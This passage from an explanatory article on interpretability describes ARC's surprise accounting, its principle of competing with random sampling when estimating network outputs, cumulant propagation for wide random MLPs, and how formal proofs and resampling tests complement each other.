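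Surprise accounting addresses a problem with causal scrubbing, where a table of the network's answers can replace the whole network and still get a perfect score. Each entry in such a table adds bits to the explanation's total. The table is a good explanation only if no other explanation has a lower total, as may be the case for a network that has memorised unrelated facts. In this example, ARC knew that 23 bits was the lowest possible total, barring a fluke, because it had built the circuit by negating a random half. For a trained network, someone might always notice another pattern that lowers the total.

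### Estimating behaviour without sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an account of its 2025 research, replaces the search for good explanations with a more concrete goal. Given a network's parameters and a short explanation of its structure, an algorithm should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same time. The matching sampling principle is ARC's name for the belief that this is always possible.

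If a network's output has variance *V*, averaging *N* random runs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of *V*/*N*. The new algorithm is allowed about as much time as those *N* runs, and its error must be no larger than *V*/*N*. It must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the algorithm may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, unless there were an explanation for why the other outputs should also be 1.

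An algorithm that only matched sampling would save no computation, but ARC expects one that can match it on every network to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. ARC's example is a disaster that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to produce the disaster once. Someone who knows about the three failures can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

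The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could just state the average. ARC now divides the input into two parts. Once the explanation is fixed, a value for one part is chosen at random, and the algorithm has to estimate the average over the other part. There are too many possible values for a short explanation to list the average for each.

By late 2025, ARC had an algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating how much of a sphere satisfies several random conditions at once. It also had experimental evidence and a proof sketch for MLPs with random parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops the MLP result.

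Cumulant propagation starts from the known distribution of the inputs and computes statistics of the activations one layer at a time. These are the averages, variances, correlations between pairs of neurons and, if time allows, relationships among larger groups. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and the method has as much time as 5 million random runs would take, it can track pairs but not groups of three, because there are a billion of those. The theorem covers the average error over random parameters as the layers become very wide, so it does not guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

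Trained networks are the harder case because training creates the structure that an explanation would have to describe. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress but no full solution for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In a more recent overview, an ARC researcher wrote that the organisation does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to correct an estimate. He added that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC continued to fail on simple examples.

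### What a low cost rewards

Proof length and total surprise both fall when a network has regularities that allow a shorter description. A shortcut can also supply such regularities, so a short proof or low total surprise is not by itself evidence for the intended function over a shortcut, as in the previous section. The range of inputs the proof covers matters more. For the background network, a very short proof can establish 100% accuracy on the training distribution, but no valid proof can guarantee more than 50% accuracy when all combinations of shape and background are weighted equally.

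Surprise accounting depends on a similar choice. If we take the training distribution as given, the agreement between shape and background adds nothing to the total surprise. If the agreement itself needs explaining, each of 1,000 pictures adds 1 bit, much as each matching pair of gates did. But a simple explanation, such as a photographer using a different studio for each kind of object, may remove most of those 1,000 bits.

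Gross and colleagues avoided this problem because "the largest of four numbers" defines the right answer for every input. When designers have such a definition, a proof of high accuracy on all inputs makes the mechanism less important, since the accuracy holds whatever produces the answers. Running the model on every input proves this but reveals nothing about how the model works, and only the shorter proofs are evidence about the mechanism.

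Proofs and resampling tests also fail in different ways. If 10,000 random swaps leave the output unchanged, the true failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but the test would almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs. A hypothesis that passes can also fail later, for instance when a critic adds a relationship it had ignored. A valid proof covers every input in its scope, and no later discovery about the network can make it false, but it may guarantee much less than is true. The cubic proof guarantees only that the model is wrong on at most 4.7% of inputs, or nearly 800,000 sequences, while the actual error rate is 0.08%. Testing 10,000 random inputs would estimate the error rate far more accurately, but would guarantee nothing about any particular input left out of the sample.

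Tests and proofs can work together. When Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. This test takes little compute, and its result suggested which part of the model the proofs could treat as noise. The proofs then bounded how much that noise could lower accuracy.
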